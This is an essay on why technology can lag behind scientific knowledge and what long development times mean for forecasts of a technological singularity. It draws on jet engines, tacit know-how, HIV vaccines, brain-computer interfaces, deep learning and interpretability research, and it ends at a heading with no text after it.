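# Why technology can lag behind knowledge, and what long development times mean for forecasts of a technological singularity

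## The claim and the singularity forecasts it answers

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology advances so fast that people can no longer predict or steer human affairs. In models of economic growth, the word refers more narrowly to growth that passes every limit before some finite date. The general idea goes back at least to the 1950s, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled talking with John von Neumann about accelerating progress and an approaching point beyond which human life could not go on as before. Most forecasts since then have rested on the idea that once artificial intelligence (AI) does the research, knowledge will grow far faster than people could make it grow, and new technology will follow.

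An old objection concerns the last step, from knowledge to working technology. People have to build a device, test it, find out why it fails and learn to produce it in quantity, and some of this work may take time no matter how much they know. An explosion of knowledge might therefore lead to an explosion of technology only much later, or not at all. The objection is stronger against some forecasts than others, because the forecasters argued in different ways.

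### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The British mathematician Irving John Good supplied the argument that most people now have in mind. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design one better still. Good called the resulting rapid acceleration of AI progress an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and that people would never need to invent anything again.

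Good's inference goes from *designing* a better machine to *having* one. A design is knowledge, and Good leaves out the time it takes to build the machine. That omission matters little if the improvement is software, but it could matter a great deal if the improvement needs a new chip factory. One obstacle Good did name was a lack of knowledge. To design the first machine, people would have to understand more about the brain, or about thought, or both. Good's remark about the last invention goes well beyond AI, and it holds only if inventing, in every field, is mainly thinking.

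In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He called its arrival a singularity, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", because people cannot foresee what much greater minds will do. He thought that without superhuman minds there would be no true singularity, only a glut of technology that society never properly absorbed.

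Vinge also explained why he expected rapid progress, and his explanation shows what he assumed about technology. Animals adapt only about as fast as natural selection works, because selection has to try each variation out in the world. People can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying things out in their heads. Vinge argued that machines running such mental trials at much higher speed would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and other animals, and that developments once expected in a million years would probably arrive in the next century. The analogy holds as long as the mental trial gives the right answer. An engineer who cannot calculate whether a turbine blade will crack has to run the turbine and wait, so thinking faster saves very little time.

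Vinge did describe a future without a singularity. In it, hardware stops improving in the early 2000s because nobody can automate the increasingly complex design work, and people live in a golden age that is also the end of progress. The obstacle is again a lack of knowledge, rather than slow factories or slow tests. Paul Allen and Mark Greaves made a related argument about complexity in 2011.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil bases his forecasts on technological trends. His law of accelerating returns holds that technologies improve exponentially, and that whenever one nears a barrier, a new one takes over. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he predicted that AI would reach human level around 2029 and that humans and computers would essentially merge around 2045, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (2026). Kurzweil reaffirmed both dates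 in 2024.

Kurzweil based the later date on the computing capacity the world would buy each year. He expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second by the mid-2040s, and the world to spend about $10¹² a year on computing. A year's spending would then buy 10⁹ × 10²⁶ = 10³⁵ calculations per second. He put the capacity of all living human brains at roughly 10²⁶ calculations per second, so each year's new machines would have about a billion times that capacity.

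The objection applies less easily to this case. The historical record of computing covers machines that companies built and sold, so the curve already includes the time they spent testing chips and building factories. Kurzweil makes his assumption later, when he extends the law from computing to medicine and materials, and when he treats a vast quantity of computation as the sign of a transformation in human life generally.

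### Knowledge, capability and development time

The jet engine illustrates the difference between knowledge and technological capability. *Knowledge* is what people have recorded and understood, including theories, data, proofs and designs on paper. *Technological capability* is what people can make and operate reliably at a usable cost and scale. Frank Whittle, a British air force officer, had the knowledge for a turbojet when he applied for a patent in January 1930. He first ran an engine on a test bench in April 1937, but technological capability came later. A Royal Air Force squadron received jet fighters in July 1944, and the first jet airliner carried paying passengers in May 1952.

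*Development time* is the time from the first demonstration of a principle to a technology that works in use. For Whittle's jet engine, that is seven years if "in use" means in a fighter squadron and fifteen if it means in an airline. Counting from the patent instead gives twenty-two years for the airliner. All three figures are correct, but the largest is about three times the smallest, so a development time means little without a stated start and end.

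After that comes *diffusion*, the spread of a finished technology through firms and households. Airlines kept flying mostly propeller aircraft for the rest of the 1950s, although by then anyone with enough money could order a jet. Slow diffusion is a common reason for doubting that AI will change daily life quickly, but whether the technology exists is a separate question.

### The argument and its three strengths

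The argument from development time has no canonical version. The writer Kevin Kelly put a well-known form of it in an essay against what he called "thinkism", and the philosopher Max More objected that a superintelligence would still have to work through slow human organisations to change anything physical. Written out as premises, it goes roughly like this:

1. A singularity requires technological capability, and not only knowledge, to advance extremely fast.
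2. Knowledge becomes capability only through development: somebody builds the thing, tests it, corrects it and learns to produce it.
3. Development contains serial steps, which cannot begin until an earlier step has given its result, and some of these take time that more knowledge, intelligence or money cannot remove.
4. For the technologies on which a singularity depends, that time is long compared with the pace a singularity requires.
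5. Therefore technology will not advance fast enough for a singularity, however fast knowledge grows.

Supporters of this argument tend to conflate three claims. The weakest is that technology lags behind knowledge. A stronger claim is that development would take some minimum time even if developers knew everything they could use and had unlimited money. The strongest is that no singularity will occur.

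Hardly anyone disputes the lag, and a lag on its own threatens no forecast except in its date. If every discovery took exactly ten years to become a product, an explosion of knowledge in 2030 would give an explosion of technology in 2040. (A delay inside the feedback loop, where each machine has to exist before it can design the next, also slows the growth itself.)

A long record of lags does not establish a minimum lag either, as Whittle's engine shows. The Air Ministry took little interest in his patent, and it lapsed in 1935 when nobody would pay the £5 renewal fee. Much of the delay before 1937 therefore came from a shortage of money and attention. After 1937 the problems were more technical: combustion was unstable, and turbine blades failed in the heat. A team with a better theory of combustion and better alloys would have solved these problems faster, so part of this delay came from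 missing knowledge, which a singularity is supposed to supply. Some delay would presumably have remained, because somebody would still have had to make the parts and run the engine for long enough to trust it.

A project's dates show only how long it took, which is an upper limit on how long it had to take. To find the minimum, an investigator has to identify the steps whose length is set by the physical process itself, and then ask whether a good enough simulation could replace them. It would also help to know whether development times have stayed long in fields where knowledge and funding grew enormously.

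Even if someone showed that any new machine with moving parts takes at least, say, five years to develop, it would not follow that there will be no singularity. A large enough workforce of AI researchers could start ten thousand such projects at once. The world would see almost nothing for five years, and then a great many new machines in a short time. The minimum for software might be only days, in which case AI could keep improving on existing chips while the machines were still in development.

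The strength of the argument also depends on which singularity is meant. If each generation of technology takes a fixed minimum time, only a limited number of generations fit before any given date, so growth can't become infinite in finite time. This rules out the mathematical singularity, which few forecasters take literally. It is a much weaker objection to Vinge's version, because a world containing minds nobody can follow would be hard to predict even if its power stations and hospitals were unchanged.

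A singularity may also fail to come for reasons unrelated to development time. For example, research may get harder faster than the researchers improve, as in Vinge's golden age.

### What laboratory leaders mean by the singularity in 2026

Knowledge is now growing in the way the forecasts require, at least in some fields. Bauschard's *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (2026) describes two examples from one week of November 2026. A mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI posted rival proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture in complexity theory five hours apart. Mathematics is the most favorable case, though, because a proof is finished once someone has checked it, with nothing to manufacture.

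Elsewhere the results are less complete. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, surveyed them in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October (Clark 2026, *Import AI 477*). He lists viruses that researchers designed from scratch with AI, and drugs designed largely by AI that are still being tested in trials. But he also gives an example from robotics, where AI systems increasingly operate laboratory equipment on their own, which could shorten the testing too.

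Several heads of AI companies have gone further and declared that the singularity has begun, or nearly has. They all sell AI, and they do not all mean quite the same thing by the claim.

Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, closed Google's developer conference in May 2026 with the words "We're at the foothills of the singularity". He later told Semafor that he interpreted the term to mean "the era that we're in". The signs of a beginning he mentioned were AI agents that had started to work, better coding, and faster progress in areas of science and mathematics.

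Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast in July, "We are now, like, in the singularity," and Elon Musk agreed. Altman means a gradual process, which Quiroz-Gutierrez contrasts with Kurzweil's unmistakable break: the transformation starts while people are still in control and daily life seems normal. Altman had already written in *The Gentle Singularity*, in June 2025, that "the takeoff has started", but he conceded that robots were not yet walking the streets, that people still died of disease and that going to space was still hard. These were all limits on what technology could do. The takeoff he described was in AI itself and was not yet visible in the rest of technology.

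Clark's statement is the most explicit. He told the finance officials in Bangkok, "The singularity is here." He uses the word to mean AI systems speeding up science and technology as a whole until humans find it hard to keep up, and he quotes Vinge in support. But his evidence mostly shows that AI can now do research at the frontier. He expects everything else to accelerate "in the coming years".

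Others reserve the word "singularity" for more than this. Experts quoted in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) answered no in July, arguing that AI cannot yet learn as it goes or make itself smarter. That argument is getting weaker. Fortune reported that by November Claude was doing most or all of the work in over a quarter of the steps in developing its successor, up from about 1% in March. But Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported in August that people still chose the research goals, validated the results and looked after the enormous computing infrastructure. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, with scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, also put the decisive event in the future. They warned in September that automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion, as Stan reports in *The window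 for action may close* (2026).

The 2026 statements are mostly claims about knowledge and AI, so someone could accept all of them and still hold that technology in general will lag. But Clark's account of what comes next does depend on fast development, because one step in it consists of things that people have to build. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026), he describes a loop in which better AI leads to discoveries, discoveries lead to better technology and infrastructure, and those lead to more capable AI.

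Clark also cited an extreme scenario from Anthropic's economists in which US output reaches $44 trillion in 2030, up from just over $30 trillion now, or more than 9% growth a year. He said, in Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026), that expansion on this scale would need new industries and inventions. Unless nearly all of them are software, they would have to go from idea to mass sale in about four years. Whittle's jet engine took seven years to get from the test bench to a single squadron, even in wartime.

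## Why scientific understanding does not by itself give the ability to build

Engineers need a great deal of knowledge that scientists have little reason to produce. Frank Whittle knew in 1930 why a jet engine should work, but seven years later his team still had to find out which alloys would survive inside a turbine and how to keep the flame steady. They couldn't have learned either from a physics textbook. Engineers also need know-how, the practical skill of making something work, which people mostly learn by doing. More science doesn't automatically supply this knowledge or skill, though it may make both much quicker to acquire.

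### What engineers know

The best-known account of engineering knowledge is Walter Vincenti's 1990 book *What Engineers Know and How They Know It*. Vincenti, who spent seventeen years in aerodynamics research at NASA's predecessor and then taught at Stanford, used five cases from American aviation to argue that engineering is more than applied science. Schmidt (2008) quotes him as calling technology "an autonomous body of knowledge".

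Vincenti distinguished six kinds of engineering knowledge, which Stacey, Eckert and colleagues summarize in *Methods as a form of engineering knowledge*. To design a jet engine, for example, engineers would need a fundamental concept of how the compressor, burner and turbine work together. They would also need criteria and specifications that turn "a good engine" into a certain thrust at a certain weight. Their theoretical tools would include physics, but also rough assumptions that they know are wrong and use because the answers are close enough. They would need quantitative data, such as how much an alloy stretches at a given temperature, and practical knowledge of which parts a factory can make and a mechanic can reach. Vincenti's last category, "design instrumentalities", covers the procedures, ways of thinking and judgement that designers use to get from one decision to the next. Stacey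 and colleagues think he left out methods, meaning explicit step-by-step procedures that engineers can teach, such as a standard way of listing how a design might fail.

Much of this knowledge had to come from experiments. William Durand and Everett Lesley tested propellers at Stanford from 1916 to 1926. No theory could predict a propeller's performance well enough, so they varied the design systematically and measured the results. Their tests gave designers usable data without revealing any new law of nature.

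In *What Engineers Know*, an interview in Invention & Technology, Vincenti said that really new knowledge comes only from trying things whose outcome nobody can foresee. One of his examples was the Britannia Bridge in Wales, which engineers designed in the 1840s to carry trains through two iron tubes with unsupported spans of 450 feet. Their tests showed that the thin iron plates along the top tended to buckle, a problem nobody had studied. Few engineers copied the bridge, but what its designers learned about buckling was used in cranes, ships' hulls and eventually aircraft.

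Vincenti's evidence shows that engineers need more than physics to build things, but it is weaker evidence that they need more than knowledge. People can write down nearly everything on his list except judgement, and an AI system could learn those things or work them out. An engineer today can calculate much of what Durand and Lesley spent ten years measuring. But Vincenti also listed seven ways engineers gain knowledge, and two of them, production and direct trial, require somebody to have built something first.

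### Know-how that nobody has written down

The physical chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea that scientists rely on *tacit knowledge*. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, define it as knowledge that nobody has formulated explicitly, and perhaps nobody can, so documents alone can't pass it on. Aircraft workers who riveted metal skins, for example, developed a feel for how hard to press. A surgeon may see that an operation is going wrong without being able to explain how they know.

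In *The TEA Set* (1974), the classic study of tacit knowledge at work, the sociologist Harry Collins followed laboratories trying to copy a new type of gas laser first built in Quebec. The scientists were competent and the design was public, yet none got a laser to work from written sources alone. Every successful copier had learned something essential through personal contact. Contact with an intermediary who had never built the laser didn't help, and even contact with a successful builder sometimes wasn't enough.

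Some attempts to build the laser failed because a wire was too long. Collins explained in Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge* that a scientist working from a circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench. The lead from there to the top electrode was then so long that its inductance, which opposes rapid changes in current, kept the laser from working. Visitors to a successful laboratory would have seen a metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode, and they could copy the frame without knowing why it mattered.

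This piece of know-how can be stated in one sentence. Written accounts left it out because people didn't understand its importance, and a good simulation of the circuit might have exposed the problem in minutes. Other skills have taken longer to pass on. Western laboratories did not repeat a Russian measurement on sapphire crystals for roughly twenty years, and Collins (2001) attributes at least part of that delay to missing tacit knowledge.

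MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that if nuclear weapons designers died out without training successors, building a bomb again would partly mean reinventing it. Their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* summarises the evidence. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, which Soviet designers set out to copy. Although they had excellent physicists and Stalin's highest priority, they took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, even though several British scientists had worked on the American bomb.

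These comparisons don't isolate the effect of know-how well. The Soviet Union had to produce plutonium in a country that the war had wrecked, and a stolen drawing of a bomb does little to speed that up. Mackenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this, and accept that builders who took short cuts might make a crude bomb fairly quickly. Their interviews with American weapons designers are more direct evidence. The designers had simulation programs of up to a million lines, but insisted that these did not remove the need for human judgement. Only a few dozen people in the United States had full experience of the work. This evidence has limits, because experts usually describe their own judgement as necessary and the interviews are more than thirty years old.

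Each person who needs a tacit skill has to spend time acquiring it, even after others have mastered it. AI could largely avoid this repetition. If a robot's neural network has learned how a well-fitted part feels, a technician can copy the network to ten thousand other robots of the same type, even if nobody can put the skill into words. The first robot still has to practise, either on real parts or in a simulation accurate enough to replace them.

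### From explaining a phenomenon to using it

Engineers can also be stuck at an earlier stage, when they understand the science but don't yet know what to build. *Technological Understanding* (de Jong and De Haro, 2026) describes what they are missing. It treats a technological artefact as a physical structure *X* that produces a phenomenon *P* to achieve a direct aim *a*. The direct aim serves an ultimate aim *A*, which people could also pursue in other ways. In a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner, *X* includes the magnets and coils, and *P* is the production of an image from magnetic signals in the body. The direct aim is a picture that meets certain specifications, and the ultimate aim is to examine a patient without surgery.

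A scientist starts from a phenomenon and asks why it occurs, whereas a designer starts from an aim and has to find both a phenomenon that could serve it and a structure that will produce that phenomenon. If one phenomenon doesn't work, the designer can try another, but usually nobody has a complete list of the possibilities. De Jong and De Haro call the skill this requires *technological understanding*. By their criterion, people understand an aim technologically if they can achieve it using an artefact that is intelligible to them, meaning that they can recognise roughly how it will behave without running it.

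MRI passes this test, but the superconducting quantum computer so far does not. Physicists can explain the quantum effects these computers depend on, but nobody has built a large one that reliably corrects its own errors. One difficulty is reading the state of each qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, accurately before it decays. Research groups are still trying out different phenomena as a basis for the machine.

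The account clearly describes the gap between science and technology, but it gives little indication of how long the gap has to last. Success is its criterion for technological understanding, so saying that engineers lack this understanding of quantum computing is close to saying that they haven't built the computer yet. De Jong and De Haro also regard the problem as one of incomplete understanding. If that is right, greater intelligence should help to solve it, as people who expect a singularity would predict.

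### Why know-how grows faster in some fields

Know-how has grown enormously in computing and in parts of medicine, while schools may not teach much better than they did a century ago. In *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How* (2002), the Columbia University economist Richard Nelson tries to explain this difference. He accepts that money is part of the answer, since drug companies, for instance, saw little profit in tropical diseases. But many needs remain unmet even though meeting them would be very profitable. When he wrote, doctors could cure Hodgkin's lymphoma and testicular cancer but not breast or prostate cancer.

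Nelson observes that know-how tends to advance quickly in fields with a strong applied science, such as chemical engineering, which is close enough to factories to be useful and close enough to basic chemistry to draw on it. In earlier work with Edward Wolff, he had found that technology advances faster in industries whose research draws on strong sciences. To explain why some fields have strong sciences, Nelson reverses the usual order of explanation and proposes that people can develop a strong applied science where the technology itself is easy to experiment on.

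That requires developers to take the technology out of its normal surroundings and work on it in a laboratory or pilot plant, which Nelson calls working "off-line". They must be able to try variants cheaply and get a clear result soon. The result must also hold when the technology returns to ordinary use, and other people must be able to repeat it, or they can't build on it.

Sailors learned that limes prevent scurvy long before anyone knew about vitamins. Lime juice is a well-defined substance, almost anyone can follow an instruction to drink it, and its effect is obvious. A teaching method is much harder to test. When a method succeeds in an experimental school, researchers often can't specify exactly what the teachers did, the next school has different pupils, and the lasting benefits may take years to appear. Nelson thinks the same problem holds back business management and his own subject,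 economics. One way around it is to change the technology until people can experiment on it, as factory owners did when they replaced workers' coordination with machinery. He doubts that schools can do much of this, or that most people would want them to.

Nelson offered this as a preliminary theory, and it rests largely on selected examples. One of them is out of date, since the American death rate from breast cancer has fallen by more than 40% since its peak around 1989. The direction of causation is also hard to establish, because good experiments help build a science, which then suggests better experiments.

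If Nelson is roughly right, an explosion of knowledge would speed up technology very unevenly. AI systems could test millions of candidate catalysts or circuit layouts off-line, but they would gain much less in fields where the only reliable test is actual use. Vinge's machines, which run their trials mentally, are the extreme case of off-line work. Nelson agrees with Vincenti that developers always need some trials in real use, but they may need only a few if the off-line work is good enough.

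### HIV vaccines

HIV is a good test of these ideas because scientists have studied it so intensively. On 23 April 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, announced that government researchers had found the probable cause of AIDS, and said she hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Her forecast, often misremembered as a promise of a finished vaccine, was nearly right, since the first American trial in humans began in 1987. But as of 2026 there is still no licensed HIV vaccine.

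There is still no HIV vaccine, despite decades of scientific progress on the virus. Researchers had sequenced its genome by early 1985. By 1996 they had identified the main molecules it uses to enter human cells, and in 2013 they published detailed structures of its envelope protein, which protective antibodies have to attack.

Much of what researchers learned about HIV explained why ordinary vaccine methods fail against it. Vaccine developers usually try to imitate the immune response of people who recover, but almost nobody's immune system clears HIV. The virus soon inserts its genes into long-lived cells, where the immune system can't find them, so a vaccine has very little time to act. Sugars like those on human proteins cover much of the virus's envelope protein, and the exposed parts mutate quickly.

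Developers nevertheless took several vaccines into large trials that measured whether people caught HIV.

| Trial and year of main result | Vaccine approach | Result |
|---|---|---|
| VAX003 and VAX004, 2003 | Envelope protein, to produce antibodies | No protection |
| Step, 2007 | Modified cold virus, to produce T cells that kill infected cells | Stopped early; more infections in some groups of vaccinated men |
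| RV144, 2009 | Modified bird virus plus envelope protein | About 31% fewer infections |
| HVTN 505, 2013 | DNA plus modified cold virus | Stopped early; no protection |
| HVTN 702, 2020 | RV144 approach, adapted for southern Africa | Stopped early; 129 infections with vaccine, 123 with placebo |
| Imbokodo, 2021 | Computer-designed "mosaic" of many strains | About 25% fewer infections, which could be chance |
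| Mosaico, 2023 | Similar mosaic vaccine | Stopped early; no protection |

The early protein vaccines against HIV produced antibodies that worked against strains grown in laboratories but barely worked against the strains that infect people. The vaccine in the Step trial produced T cells, but these neither prevented infection nor reduced the amount of virus in people who caught it. Researchers still disagree about why the benefit seen in the 2009 Thai trial didn't carry over to South Africa. The strains, the rate of exposure and the vaccine's ingredients all differed, and the Thai benefit may have been partly luck.

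The mosaic vaccine is an example of the problem that Nelson described, in which a cheap off-line test gives results that don't hold in use. In a 2018 study, the vaccine protected two-thirds of the monkeys exposed to a related virus, but it then failed in people. No blood measurement reliably predicted whether a vaccine would protect someone, so developers had to vaccinate thousands of people and count infections.

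Most hopes now rest on broadly neutralising antibodies, which block many different strains of HIV. Some infected people develop them, usually after years. In two trials reported in 2021, infusions of one such antibody prevented about 75% of infections with strains sensitive to it. Most circulating strains were resistant, so the overall effect was small, but the trials showed that such an antibody can protect people.

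Making a vaccine that induces these antibodies is harder, because immune cells have to acquire a series of unusual mutations first. Researchers are trying to guide the cells with a sequence of different injections. In an early trial, the first injection activated the right kind of cell in 35 of 36 volunteers. A trial reported in 2025 used a second injection, made with the messenger-RNA method also used in Covid-19 vaccines, to push the cells further. Researchers need to see what each injection does in people before they can design the next one well, so these steps have to happen one after another. In 2026 the approach is still in early trials. Money is also a problem, because in 2025 the US National Institutes of Health decided not to renew funding for two research consortia that had led much of the work.

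Drugs against the same virus advanced much faster. Researchers could add a compound to infected cells in a dish and see within days whether the virus stopped multiplying. AZT, a failed cancer drug, worked in this test, and US regulators approved it in March 1987, less than three years after Heckler's announcement. By 1996, combinations of drugs could control the infection for years. This strongly supports Nelson, because the virus and the basic science were the same in both cases, and the main difference was how easily developers could test what they made.

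Some of these drugs also prevent infection in people who don't have HIV. American regulators approved a daily preventive pill in 2012 and a twice-yearly injection, lenacapavir, in June 2025. In a trial in South Africa and Uganda, none of the 2,134 young women who received lenacapavir caught HIV, compared with 16 of the 1,068 who received an established daily pill. De Jong and De Haro would say that developers kept the ultimate aim but switched to another phenomenon. Lenacapavir does much of what people wanted from a vaccine, but it protects them only as long as they keep getting injections. About 1.3 million people caught HIV in 2024, so reaching everyone at risk remains a large diffusion problem.

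A forecaster who predicted in 1984 that a medicine to prevent HIV would exist within thirty years would have been right, but would have been wrong to specify a vaccine. The vaccine's long delay shows how far technology can lag behind science. It doesn't establish a minimum development time, because for most of the forty years since 1984 developers didn't know which immune response to aim for or how to produce it.

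### Nordmann's two extrapolations

In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann makes a similar argument against the singularity. He accuses its supporters of extending the exponential growth of computing to fields where other kinds of knowledge limit progress.

One of Nordmann's examples is the "lab on a chip", which lets doctors get many more measurements from a single drop of blood. Visionaries expected it to transform diagnosis. Nordmann replied that doctors already had more measurements than they could use, and that the extra data would be of little help without great advances in physiology and pathology. He was right that measurements alone don't provide a diagnosis, but he may have overestimated the need for theory. A statistical model can find a pattern that predicts a disease before anyone can explain it, although building one requires records of who later became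 ill.

His other example was brain-computer interfaces, which turn brain activity into commands or text. Nordmann wrote that people could send a computer 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or five letters, in 2006. Enthusiasts concluded that the interfaces would be as fast as speech by 2020. He objected that users had to concentrate hard to send each bit, and that removing this limit would require much better knowledge of how particular thoughts correspond to processes in the brain.

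Even as arithmetic, the extrapolation was fragile, because its result depended heavily on the starting figure. Twenty-fold growth in four years is a doubling every eleven months. Speech at 150 words a minute is about 750 letters, or 6,000 bits at Nordmann's eight bits per letter. At that growth rate, interfaces would have reached the speed of speech around the end of 2012. But a 2002 review by Jonathan Wolpaw and colleagues put the best interfaces of the time at 10 to 25 bits a minute. Starting from 25 bits instead of 2 makes the growth over those four years much slower, and the same calculation then gives a date in the late 2040s.

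By 2020, no brain implant had let anyone communicate as fast as speech. In 2021 a man with paralysis wrote 90 characters a minute, or about 18 words, by imagining that he was moving a pen. In 2023 two teams in California recorded from the brains of women who could no longer speak clearly while the women tried to say sentences. The systems reached 62 and 78 words a minute, about half the speed of conversation, but got roughly a quarter of the words wrong. In 2024 another team reported a system that got about 97% of words right and let a man with motor neurone disease converse at about 32 words a minute. All these systems require brain surgery, and they use language software to guess likely words, so some of the information in their output doesn't come from the brain.

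Nordmann was therefore right to reject the 2020 date and to say that a short run of figures couldn't support it. But progress was much faster than his scepticism suggested. If we count bits as he did and ignore errors, the best rate rose from 40 bits a minute in 2006 to about 3,100 in 2023, doubling about every 2.7 years. He was also wrong that researchers would need to work out how thoughts correspond to brain processes. Instead, they recorded the brain activity that accompanies an attempt to move the mouth or hand, and trained a neural network to match it to sounds or letters.

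## Building things that nobody fully understands

The builders of fast brain-computer interfaces did without a theory. If developers can usually do the same, gaps in scientific understanding need not hold technology back for long, and a well-known argument against the singularity loses its main premise.

### Allen and Greaves's complexity brake

In October 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves answered Kurzweil's book in an article called *The Singularity Isn't Near* (Allen and Greaves, 2011). They thought a singularity might happen one day, but not by 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) breaks their argument into steps, roughly as follows:

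1. A singularity requires AI that at least matches people, and for that developers need new software. Running existing programs on faster computers won't do.
2. They could get the software from a detailed science of the brain, by copying a brain, or by building something equivalent from scratch.
3. The science won't be ready by 2045, because research on the brain advances irregularly and gets harder as it goes deeper.
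4. Copying requires much of the same science. A scan shows how a brain is laid out, but to make the copy run, somebody has to know how each part behaves.
5. Building from scratch is unlikely too, since AI research was making no exponential progress and faced the same growing complexity.

Allen and Greaves called the slowdown in step 3 the "complexity brake". As scientists study a natural system more deeply, they need more specialised knowledge to describe it, and their theories become more complicated. In *Why we needn't fear the "singularity"* (2015), the biomedical engineer Gerald Loeb compared brain research to astronomy. Rockets improved quickly, but astronomers were meanwhile discovering that the universe was vastly larger than anyone had thought, so the known distance to be travelled grew faster than the rockets improved. Similarly, engineers could soon put as many transistors on a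 chip as the brain has neurons, but by then neuroscientists knew that a neuron does far more than a transistor.

AI Impacts objected that the argument contains no measurements. Progress may be slow and researchers may have far to go, but without figures for the speed and the distance, nobody can tell whether they will get there before or after 2045.

### Kurzweil's reply, and the case for copying

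Kurzweil replied within days in *Kurzweil responds* (2011), complaining that Allen seemed not to have read the book whose title he was paraphrasing. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reproduces the reply's main points. Kurzweil answered the objection that his law of accelerating returns isn't a law of physics by pointing out that a gas behaves predictably although each molecule moves at random. The same could be true of technology as a whole, even if nobody can predict a single project.

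Kurzweil's most interesting argument was that people have to understand something much smaller than the finished brain. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, or nearly 800 million bytes at two bits per letter. Much of it is repetitive, and he estimated that the design information for the brain takes up only tens of millions of bytes. A brain has about 100 trillion connections, so most of the wiring must come from repeating a few patterns many times.

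This shows that a compact design exists, but it's weak evidence that people can understand the result, because a compact design can produce something very hard to analyse. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has a genome of about 100 million letters, or 25 million bytes before any compression, and a nervous system of 302 neurons. By Kurzweil's measure it should be an easy case, but modellers have tried for decades without success.

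Kurzweil also accepted more of Allen and Greaves's premise than his tone suggested. He denied wanting to simulate a whole brain without knowing what its parts do. Researchers would first study individual types of neuron and the connections between regions, then use what they learned to design AI. But his best point in hindsight, which he made almost in passing, was that much of AI had progressed without significant insight into how the brain does similar things.

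Others rejected the premise outright. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argued that people could scan a brain in enough detail and run the result without understanding how it thinks any better than they understand their own thinking. He expected scanners to capture activity as well as structure, and mentioned functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). That was optimistic, because fMRI tracks blood flow, and each point in its image covers many thousands of neurons.

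A second way to build something without understanding the science behind it is to search, by trying variations and keeping the ones that work. Natural selection produced the human brain this way, without a theory of cognition. Software developers can do something similar much faster if they can score each attempt.

### Deep learning

Less than a year after the exchange, Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students entered a neural network in an image-recognition contest. Its five best guesses missed the right label for about 15% of the pictures, compared with 26% for the runner-up. Most of today's AI developed from that approach, called deep learning.

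A deep-learning system is a large set of simulated neurons joined by adjustable numbers, called weights. To train a language model, developers hide the next word of a text, have the network assign a probability to every possible word, and score it by the probability it gave to the right one. The computer then uses calculus to work out which way to nudge each weight to improve the score, and repeats this over trillions of words. Nobody writes down rules of grammar or a theory of thought. The search is far more efficient than random variation because every attempt gives a direction for the next one.

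The first artificial neurons were simplified versions of real ones, and some early image networks borrowed their layout from the visual cortex. But they drew on the neuroscience of the 1940s to 1960s, which was far less detailed than the science Allen and Greaves thought necessary. Loeb had conceded that such "1950s style neurons" might make whole professions obsolete, but still expected real intelligence to need more biology. Eleven years later, networks of this kind are proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations.

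The developers of a language model know its architecture, its training procedure and every weight, and they can forecast fairly well how much prediction error will fall in a larger model. But they usually can't trace how the weights produce a particular answer. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) recounts researchers' attempts to find out. They first looked for single neurons that stood for single concepts, and mostly failed. In 2023 they had some success in matching concepts to combinations of neurons. But different teams' maps of the same model then disagreed, and a combination labelled "God" turned out to respond to text that had nothing to do with religion.

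Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed at a complete account of how its models work. On 3 December 2026 it announced that it was focusing on work likely to help safety within about 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Fully explaining the models has proved difficult. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are already useful, but they are not reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's team had given up ambitious reverse-engineering for similar practical work a year earlier (Nanda, Smith and colleagues 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

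In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata argues that poor tools and flawed early examples made networks look more tangled than they are. From a preliminary audit of one large language model, he estimates that roughly 90% of the units have one main function and only 2–4% remain unexplained. He calls this a working hypothesis. Even if he's right, knowing what each neuron responds to is not enough to explain how billions of them produce a proof, and the explanation will have come years after the capability.

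Step 5 of Allen and Greaves's argument failed because they assumed that people would have to design the intelligent part of the software. Developers instead designed a training procedure, which is far simpler than what it produces. The complexity brake may be real for neuroscience and still have had little effect on AI.

### The steam engine came before its theory

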